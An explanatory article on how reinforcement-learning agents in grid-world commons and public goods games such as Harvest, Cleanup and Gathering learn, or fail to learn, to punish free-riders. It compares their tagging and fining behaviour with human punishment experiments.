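# Costly punishment among reinforcement-learning agents in commons and public goods games

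## Why learning agents have trouble punishing free-riders

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. When several agents learn in the same environment, each one's rewards depend on what the others do, and problems familiar from economics appear. A fishery or an irrigation canal supports all its users as long as most of them hold back or help with the upkeep, yet each user does better by taking more and leaving the upkeep to the rest. An agent that benefits from others' restraint or work without contributing is a free-rider. Since 2017, researchers, many of them at the AI company DeepMind, have built small grid-based video games with this structure. In many of these games, an agent can fire a beam that reduces another agent's reward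 or temporarily removes it from the game.

The beam copies the way human groups often protect a shared resource, which is to penalise those who abuse it. Individuals often do this at a loss to themselves. Agents trained only on their own rewards may never do the same. The punisher loses something immediately, while the benefit comes later and goes to everybody, which would discourage any self-interested player. Learning agents face a further difficulty because the standard training algorithms may fail to register the later benefit, even when the punisher's share of it outweighs the initial loss.

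### A public goods game with fines

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple public goods game as a test case. Five players each start a round with 1 unit and either keep it or put it into a common pot. The game triples the pot and splits it equally among all five players, whether or not they contributed. Each contributed unit therefore gives 0.6 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.4 while the other four gain 0.6 each.

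| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping | Payoff from keeping, less fines of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |

Keeping the unit earns a player 0.4 more than contributing it in every row, although all five players get 3 each if they all contribute and only 1 each if they all keep it. Contributing earns more once fines total more than 0.4 for each round of free-riding. Tang and colleagues derive the same threshold from the learning update. If each of the other four players fines a non-contributor by δ, the update to a player's probability of contributing is proportional to 0.6 − 1 + 4δ, which is positive when δ exceeds 0.1. The cost of imposing fines does not appear in that expression because a player pays it whether or not they contribute.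 Large enough fines therefore encourage contribution, but why any player would impose them remains an open question.

Suppose four players contribute and the fifth does not. One of the four pays 1 to impose a fine well above 0.4, and the fifth player contributes from the next round on, which gives each of the other four 0.6 a round. After two rounds the punisher has gained 1.2, so it is 0.2 ahead after subtracting the 1 it paid. Its profit keeps growing as long as the threat of another fine is enough to keep the fifth player contributing. The other three contributors paid nothing towards the fine, so each of them is 1.2 ahead after two rounds.

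Costly punishment is an action that lowers both another agent's reward and the punisher's own. Experiments on learning agents do not all measure the cost in the same way. It can be an immediate fee (1 in this example), the time an agent spends punishing instead of earning, or the total after later benefits, which in this example is a net loss of 1 at first and a net gain of 0.2 two rounds later. Punishment that carries a fee can therefore still be profitable overall.

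The three bystanders are second-order free-riders because they benefit from another agent's punishing and do not punish. Each of the four contributors would rather be a bystander than the punisher, so all four may wait, and then nobody imposes the fine. Tang and colleagues therefore call punishment a form of "second-order altruism". The problem is worse if the players know which round is the last, because a fine in that round cannot affect later behaviour, so a selfish player will not impose one. Everyone can foresee this, so the threat of a fine does not deter free-riding in the last round, and the same reasoning then removes the threat from the round before it and every earlier one.

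### What people do

People do not behave as that argument predicts. *An individualistic approach to institution formation* (Ramalingam et al., 2014) describes an early experiment by Yamagishi (1986) in which subjects in a public goods game could voluntarily pay into a sanctioning institution. Yamagishi's title, "The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good", refers to the second-order problem that everyone benefits from the sanctions but would prefer others to fund them.

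Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested communication and sanctioning in groups sharing a common-pool resource, such as a fishery or grazing land. Some groups could only talk, either once or repeatedly. Others could only sanction each other, and others talked once and then had repeated chances to sanction. The same people stayed together for a number of periods they did not know in advance, and could build reputations. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, pointed out that these conditions gave people material reasons to punish, and designed their own experiment to remove them.

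The participants, 112 students at the University of Zurich, played in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per period. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each group member, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group gained overall. After seeing what the others had contributed, players could assign punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for the period by 10 percent, and the punisher's fee rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. Everyone played ten periods with punishment and ten without, and knew the length of each set. In the fixed groups, the same four people played together every period, but the software shuffled the order of contributions on screen so that nobody could track another player across periods. In the changing groups, the software formed new groups of four each period.

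Mean contributions in the fixed groups were 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17.0 with it. In the changing groups they were 3.7 and 11.5. The gap was wider in the final period, when 82.5 percent of subjects in fixed groups contributed everything they had with punishment and 53 percent of the same subjects contributed nothing without it. Most of the punishment fell on people who contributed less than the rest of their group, but some fell on people who contributed more. In a questionnaire afterwards, subjects' explanations for this included error, a wish to come out ahead of others, and revenge by people who had been fined earlier and guessed that cooperators were responsible.

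After fees and fines were subtracted, groups with punishment earned less overall in the early periods than groups without it. Punishment began to raise earnings in period 4 for fixed groups, but only in the last two periods for groups whose members changed. By the end, the gains were roughly 20 percent for fixed groups and 10 percent for changing groups.

The speed of the subjects' response to punishment matters as much as its size for a comparison with learning agents. In fixed groups, punished subjects raised their contributions in the next period in 89 percent of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average. In changing groups, the figures were 78 percent and 3.8 tokens. Contributions also jumped in the first period after the experimenters introduced punishment, before anyone had imposed a fine, because the subjects had read the rules and could anticipate being fined.

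The motive is easiest to isolate in the changing groups, where a punisher had almost no chance of meeting the same three people again in the next period. Fehr and Gächter ran another experiment of this kind in 2002. Elster (2005) explains that such punishment is called "altruistic" because the punisher cannot gain from the target's better behaviour in later games, but third parties can.

These results do not carry over to every shared resource. *Cooperation and Punishment* used a linear game, in which each token contributed brings the same return. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* used a nonlinear game, which is closer to a real fishery. It reports that peer punishment raised neither cooperation nor the yield from the resource, whereas non-binding agreements among the players helped. The grid-world games are also nonlinear, and in their basic form the agents have no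 way to make agreements.

### How the agents learn

One complete play of a grid-world game is an episode. It typically runs for 1,000 time steps, and then the map resets. At each step an agent observes the part of the map around it, and its policy, a neural network, turns that observation into a probability for each available action, such as stepping forward, turning or firing the beam. The agent then receives a reward for the step. Training tries to raise the expected discounted return,

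V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the agent's rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set γ to 0.99, as did Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At that setting an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now.

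The early experiments used two families of algorithm. In deep Q-learning, a network estimates the return from each action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. In actor-critic methods, one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates the return the agent can expect from its current situation. After an action, the algorithm adds up the rewards of the next several steps and the critic's estimate of the return after them, then subtracts the critic's original estimate. The action becomes more likely if the result, called the advantage, is positive and less likely if it is negative.

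Each agent in these studies learns independently, with its own network and its own rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. If another agent changes its behaviour, the first agent's algorithm treats this as a change in the environment, just as it would if apples began to grow faster. Leibo and colleagues call this a kind of bounded rationality, and add that agents "do no recursive reasoning about one another's learning". They chose this approach deliberately, because they wanted to find out what social effects a given learning rule produces rather than to design a better rule.

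### What makes a game a sequential social dilemma

Cooperating takes a single move in the public goods game, but in a grid world it takes hundreds of steps of behaviour that an agent has to learn and can do to varying degrees. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the terms "cooperate" and "defect" to policies instead of actions. A sequential social dilemma is a game played over many steps in which each agent gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect. Their formal definition covered two players. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended it to any number using a Schelling diagram, which plots what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting as the number of other cooperators increases.

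With N players, write C(k) for the return of a player that cooperates while k of the others cooperate, and D(k) for the return of a player that defects in the same situation. (Hughes and colleagues number the cooperators slightly differently, but the content is the same.) The game is a sequential social dilemma if

- C(N−1) > D(0): everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect;
- C(N−1) > C(0): a cooperator does better among cooperators than alone among defectors;
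- and at least one of two temptations is present. *Fear* means that D(k) > C(k) when k is small, so that defecting protects a player from exploitation. *Greed* means that D(k) > C(k) when k is large, so that exploiting cooperators pays better than joining them.

The contributing and keeping columns in the table above give the values for a Schelling diagram, which plots an agent's payoff from each choice against k, the number of other agents who contribute. Each agent gets 3 if everyone contributes, C(4), but only 1 if no one does, D(0). Keeping still yields 0.4 more than contributing at every k. Agents therefore have a reason to defect out of fear, because a lone contributor gets only 0.6, C(0), and out of greed, because keeping yields more even when everyone else contributes. The last column shows the payoffs with fines, which remove the advantage of keeping.

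Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma *intertemporal* if, over a short enough horizon, the policy that earns the most reward is always a defecting one. Harvest and Cleanup both qualify, because selfish play brings reward immediately and the damage to the group builds up later.

### Harvest and Cleanup

Harvest is a commons game: the temptation is to take too much. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced it under the plain name "the commons game", and Hughes and colleagues published the parameters of a later version with five agents. Each apple an agent collects is worth 1. An empty spot grows a new apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two steps of it:

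| Apples within two steps | Chance of regrowth per time step | Average wait at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

In Harvest, an agent that picks every apple in a patch gains a few apples, but no more grow there for the rest of the episode. Agents can harvest sustainably by picking from dense patches and leaving both the thin patches and the apples that link one patch to the next. A free-rider picks from the thin patches while others leave them alone.

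In the public goods game Cleanup, apples (again worth 1 each) grow in a field, and a river in a separate part of the map supplies the field with water. Waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 percent of the water. The more waste there is, the slower the apples grow, and at saturation none grow. (A formula in the supplement to Hughes and colleagues, taken literally, has growth rising with waste, but this contradicts the main text and the logic of the game.) Every episode starts with a saturated river, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. Agents carry a cleaning beam, but cleaning earns no reward by itself, and an agent at the river cannot pick apples. A free-rider waits in the field for others to clean. Greed drives this dilemma more than fear does, because a lone cleaner gives up nothing by cleaning when everybody would otherwise score zero.

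Hughes and colleagues checked that both games meet the definition by training agents in modified versions. In Harvest, they forced some agents to cooperate by stopping them from picking in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small share of the group's reward to encourage them to clean. They then plotted the returns of cooperators and defectors, at different proportions of each, in Schelling diagrams.

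One of the beam's two forms is the fining beam, which Hughes and colleagues put in both games. It takes 50 from the agent it hits and 1 from the agent that fired it. Hughes and colleagues deduct the 1 only for a hit, while Jaques and colleagues describe it as deducted for firing. Neither sum goes to anyone else, so each hit removes 51 apples' worth of reward from the group. In Cleanup, punishing also takes time away from cleaning, because an agent at the river has to travel to the field before it can fine an idler there.

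The time-out beam in Perolat and colleagues' original game removes the target for 25 steps without adding or subtracting any reward. The target loses the apples it could have picked in that time, and the agent that fired loses the time it spent chasing and aiming. Perolat and colleagues contrast this with the paid fines of human experiments and think it more realistic, because it has an effect within the game and not just on the scores. An agent that removes a rival also has less competition for apples during those 25 steps, so it can benefit from the shot even if the rival learns nothing from it. A fine leaves the target free to go on picking, so apart from any disturbance the hit causes, an agent that fires a fining beam benefits only if the target behaves differently afterwards.

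### Why a learner can miss deterrence that pays

A fining beam takes 1 point of reward from the agent that fires it and 50 from the agent it hits, so it seems worth using against a neighbour that is ruining the orchard. Whether an independent learner can discover this depends on when the neighbour changes its behaviour.

Take two agents in Harvest, A and B, with numbers made up for illustration. B strips thin patches, and A fines B for it, losing 1 point of reward per hit. Suppose the fines change B's behavior only through training. After each episode, the algorithm adjusts B's network so that B strips thin patches slightly less often. Suppose also that after enough fines, B's restraint lets A collect ten extra apples in every episode. Over the whole of training, A would gain much more reward than it lost by fining B. But the update that adjusts how likely A is to fire again scores each shot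 by the rewards that followed it in the same episode. B's network doesn't change during that episode, so B carries on as before, and the only consequence of the shot that the update can measure is A's lost point.

The ten apples do arrive in later episodes, and A's algorithm counts them there. It can't trace them to the earlier shots, because by then they come whether A fires or not. A gets 9 extra apples in an episode where it fires once and 10 in an episode where it doesn't fire. Adding a critic doesn't help. The critic learns to predict the extra apples, and the advantage subtracts that prediction, which again leaves only the apple lost by firing. Every update, early and late in the process, therefore pushes A towards firing less. Once A has more or less stopped, B can free-ride without being punished and can learn to do so again.

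This is an inference from the form of the algorithm, not an experimental finding, and it follows fairly directly from the independence assumption that Leibo and colleagues state. Running the game without episode breaks would barely help, because at γ = 0.99 a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004.

Learning to punish free-riders is a severe case of credit assignment, the task of working out which earlier action caused a later reward or loss. Hughes and colleagues name credit assignment over time as one of the two things that make these dilemmas hard, along with collective action. They mainly mean the defector's problem: an agent that over-harvests has to connect an empty orchard with apples it took hundreds of steps before. That connection is hard to learn, but both events occur in the same episode. The benefit of deterring a free-rider can arrive after the episode in which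 the punishment took place. An independent learner is then in much the same position as a punisher in Fehr and Gächter's changing groups, who paid a fee to punish someone while the benefit went to whoever met that person next. Many of their subjects paid anyway, for reasons other than future earnings. An agent trained only on its own apples has no such motive unless a designer supplies one.

The gap is not absolute, because some training methods adjust the networks while an episode is still running, though each adjustment is small. More importantly, B's policy may already contain a response to punishment. The networks that Jaques and colleagues trained have a memory, so an agent can behave differently after a hit within the same episode. It can also move away from whoever is firing, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that in Harvest keeping clear of the policing agent may amount to cooperating.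 If B backs off in the same episode, some of the benefit enters A's return and A can learn from it. But B will acquire that response only if hits reliably follow free-riding. At the start of training agents act more or less at random, so the fines fall on restrained and greedy agents alike and carry little information about how to harvest. The agents also see only a window of 15 by 15 squares in which nothing marks out a free-rider, whereas Fehr and Gächter's subjects had a list of everyone's contributions.

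Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. The LOLA algorithm accounts for how other agents learn when it updates its own policy. Hughes and colleagues added an intrinsic reward, a term that comes from the designer rather than the game, which lowers an agent's reward as soon as a free-rider earns more than it does. Tang and colleagues report that standard independent learners often fail to cooperate when they are given a punishment action and nothing else.

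## Tagging by purely selfish agents in Gathering and Harvest

Two experiments from 2017 gave selfish agents a beam that temporarily removed other agents from the game. The agents received no penalty for firing, no reward for a hit and no intrinsic reward, so they could gain only from apples. In both experiments, they learned to fire at each other often. Deterrence is hard for such agents to learn, but removing a rival also benefits the shooter much more directly, by leaving it more apples.

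### Gathering

In Gathering, a game by Leibo and colleagues, two agents share a small map with a patch of apples. Each apple is worth 1 and reappears a fixed number of frames after an agent picks it, regardless of how many others the agents have taken. Agents can also fire a beam in a straight line, and two hits "tag" the target, which removes it from the game for a set time. Both agents learned by deep Q-learning.

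Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples regrew and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game, and trained agents for 40 million steps in each version. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training, and later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases.

A made-up example shows why both the removal time and the apple supply matter. Suppose an agent can pick at most one apple every 5 steps, and the patch also yields one apple every 5 steps. Two agents sharing the patch each get one apple every 10 steps. An agent that spends 5 steps aiming gives up half an apple. If its rival then disappears for 25 steps, it picks 5 apples instead of 2.5, so it comes out 2 apples ahead. If the rival disappeared for only 5 steps, the agent would break even. If the patch yielded two apples every 5 steps, both agents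 would already be picking as fast as they could, so an agent that stopped to aim would lose a whole apple and gain nothing from removing its rival.

The tagger collects this profit within the same episode, even if the rival's policy doesn't change. At a discount factor of 0.99, an apple 25 steps away is worth 0.78 of an apple now. Tagging for profit therefore largely avoids the credit assignment problem that stops an independent learner from discovering deterrence.

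The effects of changing the agents fit this account. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards tagged more, presumably because the extra apples come after the tagging. Agents with larger networks also tagged more, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of aiming at a moving rival. A larger store of past experience reduced tagging, and the researchers suggest that it helped agents learn to dodge more than it helped them learn to aim.

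Leibo and colleagues class frequent tagging as defection and leaving the rival alone as cooperation. They took aggressive policies from the harsher versions of the game and peaceful policies from the milder ones, and played them against each other. Most of the versions that met the definition of a social dilemma had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Two aggressive agents took turns tagging each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none.

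### Twelve agents in Harvest

Perolat and colleagues put twelve deep Q-learning agents into Harvest, where a single hit triggered the 25-step time-out. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the algorithm could produce restraint when no other agent was there to take the apples left behind.

Individual rewards say little about the state of a group, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four measures that later studies have reused. For N agents in an episode of T steps, where Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i:

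- *Efficiency* is the group's reward per step, (R₁ + … + R_N) / T. Tagging has no direct effect on reward in this game, so efficiency counts only apples.
- *Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It equals 1 when all agents earn the same.
- *Sustainability* is the average time step at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and a map stripped early gives a much lower figure.
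- *Peace* is the average number of agents in play at each step. With twelve agents, a score of 9 means that three are in time-out at a typical moment.

On a large open map, training went through three phases.

| Phase | Episodes | Tagging | Apples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naïvety | Start to about 900 | Declines, because agents find no benefit in it | Plentiful throughout each episode; efficiency close to its maximum |
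| Tragedy | About 900 to 1,500 | Still rare | Gone about halfway through the episode at the worst point; efficiency less than half its starting level |
| Maturity | About 1,500 onwards | Rises steadily | Last the whole episode; efficiency and sustainability end slightly above their starting levels |

Efficiency was high at first because the agents moved at random and picked apples only when they bumped into them. It collapsed when they got good at harvesting. Tagging returned once apples were so scarce that removing a rival left noticeably more for the tagger, and the agents then learned to tag at higher and higher levels of abundance.

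The apples recovered because fewer agents were picking them at any one time. No agent had to harvest more carefully, but this does require a lot of tagging. Keeping an average of three of the twelve agents out takes 3,000 agent-steps of time-out per episode, or 120 hits at 25 steps each. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often used up the apples before the episode ended, and their final sustainability score was considerably lower. This is good evidence that tagging caused much of the recovery. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the same rationale for the beam in a related game, HarvestPatch, where a hit removes an agent for 50 steps.

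Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram to compare agents whose policies used the beam with agents whose policies didn't. After 3,000 episodes, taggers earned more than non-taggers regardless of how many of each there were. Tagging took time, but the tagger gained more than it lost, so no agent had a reason to become a second-order free-rider by leaving the tagging to others.

The agents tagged too much. The average return was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers, but each of the seven could have earned more by tagging too. In the only equilibrium, all twelve agents tagged.

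### Territory and inequality

An agent that can keep others away from a patch has a reason to leave some apples on it, since it will be the one to pick what grows back. Perolat and colleagues tested whether agents would learn this by letting only one of the twelve tag. That agent settled in a small part of the map, drove others out with the beam and usually kept its apples growing. The other eleven roamed more widely, stripped most of the remaining area and earned less.

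The experimenters had built in that agent's advantage, so they also tested groups in which every agent could tag, on four maps. Two maps had walled regions, each with a single entrance, and one of these maps also had denser, faster-growing apples in one corner. The third map had extra entrances to each region, and the fourth had no interior walls. Returns were more unequal on the single-entrance maps, where an agent could guard a region from one spot.

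The inequality sometimes lasted. Perolat and colleagues tracked how the agent that did best in the first 1,000 episodes of each run fared afterwards. Its lead eventually disappeared when the regions were equally rich, but the others never caught up when one region was richer. On the two maps that were harder to guard, an early lead made no lasting difference.

Perolat and colleagues point out that some real fisheries are also divided into territories, as were the resources in some laboratory experiments with people. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent test games, also includes guarding a patch. In two of its Harvest scenarios, a pair of visitors who harvest unsustainably join five resident agents. The suggested defence is to zap the visitors "whenever they approach a patch too closely".

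### Whether tagging counts as punishment

Tagging in these games lowers the target's reward and takes the tagger some time, so it is immediately costly, although the tagger usually gains overall. Whether it is punishment depends on what else the word requires. *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) starts from a definition by the biologists Clutton-Brock and Parker with three conditions: the target cheats, the victim accepts a temporary loss to harm it, and the target then cooperates more, which repays the victim.

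They contrast this with the coral goby, a small reef fish whose females are ranked by size. A dominant female may evict a subordinate that grows too close to her own size. She benefits from losing a competitor, whether or not the evicted fish later behaves differently. Tagging in Gathering works the same way. It also fails the first condition, because apples in Gathering return at the same rate whatever the agents do, so there is no over-harvesting to punish.

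In Harvest, it is harder to tell whether tagging is punishment or competition, because agents can over-harvest. If tagging is punishment, it should depend on what the target did, so an agent that takes the last apple in a patch should be more likely to get hit than one that leaves it. Competitive tagging should depend instead on whether the target is within range and close to apples the tagger wants. Perolat and colleagues did not report separate hit rates for restrained and greedy agents, so their experiment doesn't directly show which it is.

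The reported evidence fits competition better. Tagging began when apples were scarce and then spread to times when they were plentiful, when over-harvesting does less damage. In the territorial experiment, the tagger fired to keep others out of its area, so hits did depend on one aspect of the target's behaviour. But a careful harvester who enters a guarded area is as much of a rival as a greedy one. This kind of tagging enforces a boundary, and any restraint in harvesting comes from the agent that holds the area.

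A proper test would compare targets at the same distance from the tagger and with the same number of apples nearby. Otherwise, greedy agents might be tagged more often just because they spend more time around contested apples. A further test would stop the targets from learning and check whether tagging still increases the tagger's reward. In both 2017 games it almost certainly would, because the tagger benefits while the target is out of the game.

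Raihani and Bshary propose a broader definition than the three-part one. They would define punishment by the act alone, as something that lowers the immediate payoff of both actor and recipient. They argue that much human punishment is itself competitive, since people punish in the final round of a game and when the target will never find out, and often seem to care more about being worse off than about having been cheated. Tagging would count as punishment under this definition if apples lost while aiming count as a cost. Raihani and Bshary also report that competitive harm is more common when resources are scarce, as tagging is in Gathering.

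Their definition does not require guessing agents' motives, but it puts hits on free-riders and hits on careful harvesters in the same category. Testing whether agents learn to punish free-riders requires distinguishing the two. By that standard, neither 2017 experiment shows punishment of free-riders, although the Harvest experiment shows that a commons can recover without it.

### Agents that account for others' learning

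In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents that take account of how other agents learn, unlike the independent learners of 2017. One of their tests was CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 5-by-4 grid, with an orchard along one side and a river along the other. An agent cleans a patch of dirt by stepping onto it, and no apples grow when three or more patches are dirty. Zapping an agent within two squares has a 0.9 probability of freezing it for 5 steps. Zapping uses up a step but carries no other penalty.

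A learning-aware agent plays a series of episodes against the same partner and remembers all of them. An ordinary partner ("naive" in the study) remembers only the current episode, but its network updates after each one. The training rule credits the learning-aware agent's actions with rewards from the rest of the series, including rewards after the partner has updated. The agent's updates therefore include the kind of delayed benefit that an independent learner's updates leave out, so it could in principle learn to deter.

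Agents trained only with naive partners mostly learned to exploit them. Over the series, the naive partners came to zap less and did more of the cleaning. They still earned more than naive agents paired with the other learning methods in the comparison, so the exploitation was not purely harmful to them.

Meulemans and colleagues then trained learning-aware agents in a mixed pool, where each had a 75 percent chance of meeting a naive partner and otherwise met another learning-aware agent. When two learning-aware agents played each other, they zapped less and divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by the rival methods. Their zapping rate fell during training and ended lower than in the experiment with only naive partners. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that the agents "mutually shape each other to zap less".

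That last comparison is loose because a series lasted 100 episodes in the naive-only experiment and 5 in the mixed pool, and the two experiments also used different optimisation methods and different starting points for the naive agents. The comparison with rival methods in the same pool is stronger, though it is based on five runs. Neither comparison shows whether the remaining zaps hit agents that had neglected the river. An agent in this game also has less reason to zap indiscriminately, because a frozen partner can't clean.

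The mixed pool may matter as much as the learning rule. In the same study's experiments with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. Without naive learners among their partners, they could not see how their behaviour changed another agent's policy.

### Regulating tagging

Selfish agents don't always reach the phase in which tagging lets the apples recover. In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) reproduced the 2017 pattern with deep Q-learning in a single run. They then tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), an actor-critic method that is now more common. The PPO agents over-harvested and never recovered, even with long training and different settings.

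Caftory and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the training data, though they did not test this. PPO learns only from recent play, so once every agent is greedy, all its training data comes from greedy play. Deep Q-learning also learns from stored experience from earlier in training.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) found a similar collapse with seven selfish PPO agents, although their version of Harvest has a fining beam instead of a time-out beam. On average, an apple disappeared at step 46 of 1,000, and the collective return, including fines and firing fees, was 211. Agents that also gave weight to one another's rewards reached 744.

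In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), tagging in Harvest fell towards zero under all but two of the algorithms compared, and the apples lasted to the end of the episode. Tagging may have declined because a tag in that version only moves the target to a random starting point, which reduces competition for the tagger less than a 25-step removal would. The decline could equally have come from the concern for fairness built into some of the algorithms.

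Caftory and colleagues treat excessive tagging as something a designer should regulate because it lowers the group's output in the long run. This is compatible with the 2017 finding, although the two seem opposed, because in Perolat and colleagues' Schelling diagram some tagging raised the average return, but universal tagging was more than the group needed.

Their method replaces the reward for apples with a learned one. Five agents play an episode, and the system scores the whole episode on a measure the designer has chosen, such as efficiency multiplied by peace. A neural network shared by all the agents, called the reward model, assigns a number to each observation and action. Training compares pairs of episodes and adjusts the model so that its numbers add up to more for the episode with the better score. If the totals for two episodes are s₁ and s₂, the model's estimated probability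 that the first is better is

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)).

Each agent then uses PPO to maximise the rewards the model predicts from that agent's view of the map. In one variant, the model learns from the combined records of all five agents. In the other, it learns from one agent's record at a time, labelled with the score of the whole episode.

Over five runs, both variants avoided the collapse seen among the selfish PPO agents. Adding peace to the objective made groups more peaceful than efficiency alone did, with no loss of efficiency, and the reward model gave higher values to non-violent actions. Caftory and colleagues show the size of these effects only in graphs. When efficiency was the only objective, the variant trained on combined records also learned, without being programmed to, to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with neighbours. The variant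 trained on single records did not learn this distinction.

The experiment covers one game, and the episodes were scored by a formula instead of human judgement. The agents' restraint comes from a reward the designer controls, so they aren't regulating one another. A peace score counts every time-out equally, so it discourages tagging an agent that is stripping a patch as much as tagging one that is leaving apples to regrow.

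## Inequity-averse agents in Harvest and Cleanup

Selfish agents have little reason to give up reward to fine others when the benefits arrive after the episode is over. To give agents a reason, Hughes and colleagues added an intrinsic reward that depends on how an agent's earnings compare with everyone else's. Disadvantageous inequity aversion penalises an agent for earning less than others and works like simple envy. Advantageous inequity aversion penalises it for earning more, like guilt. Each helped mainly in one of the two games. Disadvantageous aversion led agents to fine over-harvesters in Harvest, while advantageous aversion led agents to clean the river in Cleanup without relying on fines.

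### The reward for equality

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the underlying model in 1999. If player i earns rᵢ in a game with N players, its utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over all the other players j. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead of player i, and α sets how much that hurts. The second adds up how far others are behind, and β sets how much that hurts. Dividing by N−1 turns the totals into averages.

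This works for a game with a single payoff, but in a grid world rewards arrive at different moments. If one agent eats an apple at step 100 and its neighbour eats one at step 101, they have done equally well, yet a step-by-step comparison would make each of them envious in turn. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade with time, called traces. Agent j's trace at step t is

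eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ is a second number that controls the fading. If γλ were 0.97, for example, an apple would count for half as much after 23 steps. The agent's reward for the step is then what it earned in the game, minus envy and guilt terms calculated from traces:

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N−1) · Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

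(The guilt term in the original paper has a misprint that subtracts an agent's trace from itself. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give the formula as it appears here.)

Five agents played each game, and every agent could see all five traces at every step. The agents learned with A3C, an actor-critic algorithm that ran 24 copies of the game in parallel. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their best results with α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt. Fehr and Schmidt also expected envy to outweigh guilt in people, though the evidence for that is mixed.

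Even with a guilt weight of 0.05, the total guilt from eating an apple can exceed the apple's reward of 1, because the apple stays in the trace, in shrinking amounts, at every later step. Suppose γλ is 0.97 and an agent that is already ahead of everyone eats another apple. The apple adds 0.05 to the agent's guilt at that step, slightly less at the next, and so on, for a total of 0.05 / 0.03, or about 1.7.

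To check that the traces reproduced the behaviour the original model describes, Hughes and colleagues put pairs of agents in separate rooms with apples and a button. In one version, the left room held twice as many apples as the right, and the agent on the right could press the button to destroy the other's uneaten apples. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples. In another version, the left agent had all the apples and could send any it had not eaten to the other room. Guilty agents did so more often than selfish ones. The envious agents' behaviour matters for interpreting the fines in Harvest because they destroyed the apples of an agent that had done nothing wrong and had only started with more.

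### Envy in Harvest

Groups of selfish A3C agents did badly in Harvest. Groups with disadvantageous inequity aversion ate many more apples and kept eating them later into the episode. A single agent with this aversion among four selfish ones was enough to make the harvest sustainable, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to its fining the others for over-harvesting.

An agent that dislikes earning less than others has no reason to eat less, so the restraint presumably comes from the four selfish agents. They can learn it through ordinary reinforcement learning, since an action that often precedes a loss of 50 becomes less likely. The fine also makes credit assignment easier for them, because a bad consequence now follows over-harvesting almost immediately.

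Punishment used up so much of the extra harvest that Hughes and colleagues call the process "grossly inefficient", although collective return still ended well above that of selfish groups. They report both the number of apples eaten and the collective return, which subtracts fines and the fees for imposing them but not the intrinsic penalties. The difference between the two is the group's loss to punishment, which is 51 apples' worth per hit. Fifteen more hits per episode would remove 765 apples' worth, more than the entire return of 744 that the best groups reached in Mohamed and colleagues' version of Harvest.

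Hughes and colleagues compare this waste to human experiments, including Fehr and Gächter's. People respond to the mere threat of a fine, whereas the agents learn what the beam does only from hits. Some firing therefore probably has to continue, although the study does not report how the number of fines changed over training.

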